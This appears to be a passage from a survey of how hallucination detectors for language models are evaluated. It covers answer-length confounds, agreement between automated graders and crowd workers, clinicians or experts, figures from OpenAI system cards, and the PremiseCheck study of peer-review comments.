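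Answer length probably explains much of the inflation under ROUGE labels. Long answers get low ROUGE scores, and some detectors' scores also track length. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding facts. With four repetitions, AUROC on the Google queries rose from 0.852 to 0.964 under ROUGE labels.

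Length is also a real clue, because wrong answers tended to be longer even by the judge's labels. The team tested simple rules based on length, using prompts with five examples of short answers. With Mistral, the average length of several answers to a question had an AUROC of 0.71, which was higher than EigenScore (0.69) and perplexity (0.64) but lower than semantic entropy (0.73). With Llama, the same rule scored 0.72, below all three detectors. A rule based on how much the lengths varied scored 0.75, compared with 0.78 for perplexity. The best detectors therefore measure something besides length, but they scored only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than the best length rules.

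A detector that relies on length will wrongly flag long correct answers. This matters more for chatbot explanations, which are often long, than for answers to trivia questions.

The GPT-4o-mini judge's labels are better than ROUGE's, but they can't replace human ratings. About a quarter of the judge's flags in the human study were wrong, so part of the remaining error in the table may come from the labels rather than the detectors.

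### When raters and machines disagree

All these comparisons assume that the raters are right. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) challenges that assumption. It introduced SAFE, a detector that checks each claim with Google searches. SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72 percent of claims. The researchers then reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76.

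If every label that SAFE and the crowd workers agreed on was correct, SAFE was right about 93 percent of the time (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76) and the workers at most 79 percent. But SAFE's own developers settled the disagreements. The workers had also checked claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, so some of the workers' labels that were counted as mistakes may have been correct based on Wikipedia alone. Because crowd workers are not experts, the result supports replacing them with a machine for this kind of task, but not replacing a professional fact-checker or a doctor.

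The VeriFact study comes closer to testing a detector against experts, with 25 clinicians checking summaries of hospital stays. The detector's labels matched the clinicians' combined and adjudicated labels up to 92.7 percent of the time, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5 percent. Chung and colleagues took this to suggest that the detector outperforms the average clinician.

However, the two percentages measure different things. Two clinicians can disagree because either one is wrong, but a detector disagrees with a carefully settled label mainly when the detector is wrong. Suppose two clinicians choose between two labels, and each is right with probability a, independently of the other. They would agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 88.5 percent when a is about 94 percent. By this rough calculation, a typical clinician would match a perfect label slightly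 more often than the detector matched the combined one. The detector is probably about as accurate as one clinician on these claims, which is still useful because clinicians label claims so slowly.

OpenAI made a similar comparison for its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A language model with web access extracted claims from ChatGPT's responses and looked for errors. People independently checked the claims and agreed with the model on 75 percent of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and reports that the model tended to identify more real errors than the people did. The company doesn't state how many disagreements it inspected or who inspected them.

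Disagreement on 25 percent of claims is large compared with the share of claims that the grader marked as wrong. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* puts that share at 4.5 percent for GPT-5 with reasoning, 9.6 percent for GPT-5 without it, 12.7 percent for o3 and 12.9 percent for GPT-4o. If people had checked a random sample of GPT-4o's claims and rejected every one of the grader's flags, that would account for only 12.9 points of disagreement. They would also have had to find errors in at least another 12 percent of the sample, in claims that the grader had passed. That is unlikely, because the grader finds more errors than people do. The sample probably contained an unusually high share of flagged claims, or the people used a different scale. Without those details, the 75 percent agreement figure does not show how many of the grader's flags were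 wrong.

The comparison between models is more reliable. GPT-5's hallucination rate with reasoning was 65 percent lower than o3's, and a grader that made the same kinds of mistakes on both models would be unlikely to produce a gap that large by chance.

In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested the model on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. One measure is whether the model repeats the reported error, so the test starts from human judgments, although users can be mistaken. OpenAI reports no human check of the grader for this test. Elsewhere in the card, it plays down an apparent increase in fabricated facts, partly because the judge for that category has "lower precision". It adds that such fabrications are very rare, and when errors are rare, most of a detector's flags are likely to be wrong.

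### A 2026 model against expert labels

Newer models still do not match human raters on difficult material. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collects 9,267 comments from peer reviews of 217 papers. The labels are based on the judgments of researchers in each field, and a comment counts as an error if it states or implies something the paper does not support. For example, one reviewer complained that the authors had tested their technique only on a model called Gopher, but an appendix gave results for another model.

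GPT-5.5 read each paper in full and estimated the probability that a comment was correct. Its AUROC was 0.63 for papers on language processing, 0.67 for machine learning and 0.68 for the natural sciences. When it answered without reasoning first, its AUROC on the language processing papers was 0.49, no better than chance.

The team's own system, also called PremiseCheck, has a language model rewrite a comment as up to six explicit statements without seeing the paper. A cheaper model then estimates whether the paper supports each statement, and the comment's score is the lowest of these estimates. PremiseCheck's AUROCs were 0.63, 0.69 and 0.68, about the same as GPT-5.5's, and it cost half as much.

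On the language processing reviews, PremiseCheck and GPT-5.5 again had similar AUROCs but gave different verdicts. Only 4.8 percent of the comments in these reviews contained an error. Among the 5 percent of comments that PremiseCheck rated most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random selection, so about 10 to 14 percent of these flags were right. GPT-5.5's most suspicious comments were hardly better than a random selection. When the team gave each system all of a review's comments at once and averaged the two systems' rankings, AUROC rose to 0.72, which suggests that the systems make partly different mistakes.

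These results look much worse than Claude Opus 4.7's on NeurIPS reviews, where 17 of its 20 flags were right. The cause of the difference is unclear because the two tests used different models, and the labels applied to whole reviews in one and to single comments in the other. The experts who labelled the language processing reviews had also read the other reviews and the authors' replies, which GPT-5.5 did not have, and authors often point out exactly where a reviewer has misread them.

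Three annotators traced 164 of PremiseCheck's failures to their causes. In the language processing reviews, 40 percent of the errors it missed had questionable labels, so the experts may have been wrong about those. The main cause of false positives was the rewriting step, which in 58 percent of them had added to, redirected or blurred what the reviewer wrote. The system then correctly found that the paper did not support the altered statement. In the natural sciences, the most common cause (45 percent) was the step that compares a statement with the paper.

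GPT-5.5 agreed with people much more closely on another task in the same study. Experts had marked some natural science comments as incorrect and explained why, and GPT-5.5 had to classify each mistake as factual or a matter of judgment. On 178 comments, its answers had a kappa of 0.76 with one of the paper's authors and 0.77 with another, while the two authors had a kappa of 0.70 with each other. For this task, the model was given the expert's explanation and only had to classify the mistake. It did badly when it had to find an error in a long paper without being told that there was one.
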